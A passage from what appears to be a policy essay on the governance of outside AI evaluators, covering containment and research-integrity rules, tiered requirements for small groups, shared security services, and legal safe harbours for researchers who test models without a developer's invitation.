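Containment should apply at every level, because an agent built on a public model can still attack a stranger's website. The basic rules of research integrity should also apply at every level, because disclosing funding, describing methods and correcting mistakes take little effort, and readers need them from a group of five as much as from METR.

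Kalkar and colleagues would also adjust requirements to an evaluator's size. For example, a small organisation could provide written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of having a compliance department. This makes sense for paperwork but not for security, because a stolen secret does the same damage regardless of the size of the organisation it was stolen from.

Tiers could keep small groups at the lowest level. None of the five African benchmarking projects documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision. Shared services would help such groups move up. Several universities could pay for one security team to run their network and answer alerts, or a small group could do its sensitive work in a shared facility. Kalkar and colleagues would allow several organisations to bid for an evaluation together, with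 one of them accountable for all the work. A group of Kiswahili speakers could then join a larger evaluator's project without building its own secure network, provided the group had a say in the scoring. Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of their proposed common fund for training, shared methods and new entrants.

### Protecting researchers who aren't invited

Researchers can test public models without a developer's invitation, but the developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue. Adan and colleagues mention calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise people who test models responsibly. It would need to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a group that relies on one company's API could lose its research if the company closes its account, even if the law is on the group's side.

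The Illinois act gives outside researchers little help. Its whistleblower rules protect a developer's own employees who deal with the most serious safety incidents, but apparently not an academic or a METR researcher who works in the developer's office. The act does help by not counting it as deployment when a developer gives a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation, so the developer can share a model early without having to publish its safety report yet.

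The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, offers much broader protection. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This could protect an evaluator whose carelessness let an agent break into a stranger's computer, but not an unlicensed academic who honestly reported a dangerous flaw. A better law would protect anyone who tests responsibly and publishes honest findings, and would leave evaluators liable when their negligence harms outsiders.
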